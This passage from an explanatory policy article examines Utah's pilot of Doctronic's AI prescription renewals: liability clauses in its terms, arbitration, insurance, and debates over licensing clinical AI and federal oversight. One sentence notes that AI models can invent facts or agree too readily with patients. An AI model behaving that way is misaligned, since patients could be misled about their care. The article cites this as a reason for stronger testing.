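The office argued that Doctronic was "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure" for a human clinician. It proposed three changes:

- delete the malpractice clause and put nothing in its place
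- stop denying a doctor–patient relationship in the case of renewals
- stop applying the cap to claims about renewals

The office also wanted changes to several related clauses. In the June terms, one clause prohibited users from relying on the service without a physician's prompt review. If that clause had applied to renewals, Doctronic could have argued that a patient broke the terms simply by taking the tablets.

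By June 2026, Doctronic had revised its *Terms of Service* to include a separate section for Utah renewals, which exempted them from that restriction. The exemption also lifted a ban on users with "any history of psychiatric issues", which had made no sense for a service that renews sertraline. The new terms described the renewals as "physician-authorized" and said that Doctronic's physicians "provide care directly" through the service. That wording should make it harder for the company to deny a doctor–patient relationship, but the company will find it difficult to justify in phase three, when physicians will not read most of the renewals.

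It is less certain whether the malpractice clause and the cap still apply to renewals. The state's slides list updates to the terms "to clarify liability" without giving details. The FAQ says that contracts prohibit the companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, but Doctronic's October 2025 agreement contains no such prohibition. The FAQ's list of changes to that agreement does not mention one either.

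The terms still require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. The 22 November 2026 version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* also had users give up the right to join a class action, though they could opt out of both provisions. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but it is usually private and does not set a precedent. If most claims go to arbitration, courts will have few chances to resolve the uncertainty that Mello described.

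### Insurance

According to the FAQ, Utah's agreements require each company in the renewal pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure itself. But Doctronic's published agreement requires only that the company have the "financial resources" to use the technology responsibly. The state may have added an insurance requirement in an unpublished amendment, or the FAQ may describe newer agreements without noting that Doctronic's differs.

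Doctronic told Marketplace that it had a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. The public sources do not give the policy's limit or exclusions, and the company could drop the policy unless the state requires it.

The option to self-insure gives patients weaker protection, because the company would pay claims out of its own money. A large hospital system can usually do that, but several serious claims could bankrupt a startup founded in 2023. Liability insurance generally pays only when the company is legally liable, so a valid malpractice waiver or a $200 cap would have made even a generous policy nearly useless to patients.

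### Mello on gradual expansion

Mello is on the state's advisory group. In a commentary summarized by Stanford Health Policy, Mello wrote that Utah's pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" because it addresses real barriers to care.

But Mello worries that the pilot will lead to AI taking on more tasks, comparing it to the camel's nose in the tent, and wanted someone to be "firmly holding the reins" when that happens. Each new task could also remove a reason for patients to see a doctor. According to Stanford Law School, physicians use expired prescriptions to bring people in for checks on other health problems, and an AI renewal may take away that chance.

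Doctronic's founders told Fortune in January that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if the system proved safe. Pavelle has mentioned strep throat and recurrent urinary infections, and said that expansion to other states was "in the works", according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Oskowitz imagines the AI ordering tests and analyzing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

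Successful renewals would be weak evidence for most other uses of the AI, because the pilot doesn't test whether it can, for example, diagnose a sore throat. Utah would have to change the agreement or sign another before Doctronic could prescribe new drugs, which gives the state a clear point at which to demand separate evidence. The office says that "nothing is excluded forever" but that it requires stronger evidence for riskier uses.

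### Bressman's case for licensing AI

Eric Bressman thinks governments should license clinical AI roughly as they license doctors. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Device clearance works well for a program that reads scans because researchers can test it on a fixed set of scans. But generative AI can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and advise a patient in the same conversation, which is closer to what a clinician does.

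A license would combine an entry test with continuing supervision. Bressman (2026) argued in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that passing a medical exam is no longer a useful test for AI, because a model can do well on one and still invent facts, agree too readily with the patient or give different answers to the same question. He wants developers to measure those risks against national standards before patients use the system. He cites as a precedent American medical education, which varied widely in quality until the reforms that followed the Flexner Report, a critical 1910 survey.

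Three other physicians and researchers, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter, have endorsed the licensing approach, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Utah is considering a similar form of licensure, one of four possible long-term models listed in the state's slides. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement.

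Bressman's argument is stronger for the broad AI doctor that Doctronic hopes to build than for the current pilot. Renewing about 190 drugs at the same dose is narrow enough to test with a large set of prepared cases, much as the FDA tests a device. Licensing would also leave some of the liability problem unsolved. Software has no livelihood to lose along with a license, as a doctor does, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. Regulators would also have to decide how much Doctronic could change its model before it needed a new license.

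Bressman is more persuasive when he objects to companies defining their own benchmarks and deploying their systems first, with a promise to study performance later. The Office of AI Policy replies that companies can only propose benchmarks, which the state must approve. But the benchmarks approved for Doctronic had no pass marks, and the main study before launch had not tested renewals.

### The case for a supervised trial

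The American Medical Association opposes clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as on finding an answer.

Supporters of the pilot point out that many patients already struggle to get a doctor's attention. Doctronic noted in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that renewals interested the state both as a public health problem and as a way to use health workers efficiently. State officials also hope to lower costs and prevent gaps in treatment.

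They can also argue that no laboratory test fully predicts how an AI will perform with real patients. Doctors learn by treating patients under supervision, and phase one resembles that training. If a doctor checks every decision, the state can collect evidence at fairly low risk, and it can stop if the results are bad.

This is a good argument for phase one, but it supports phase two only if the state uses the trial to answer important questions, such as how often the AI and the doctor both miss a problem. New doctors begin supervised training only after years of study and exams, so the comparison also supports Bressman's demand for more testing beforehand.

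### The federal position

The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). It has not approved the system either. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation", according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

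Doctronic maintains that its AI is practicing medicine, which states regulate. Bressman thinks the system meets the definition of a medical device in FDA guidance, which would put it under federal rules. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe with a state's approval, but as of April 2026 it had not left committee.

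Utah can waive only its own rules. If the FDA changed its position, it could act against Doctronic even if the company was following its agreement with the state exactly.
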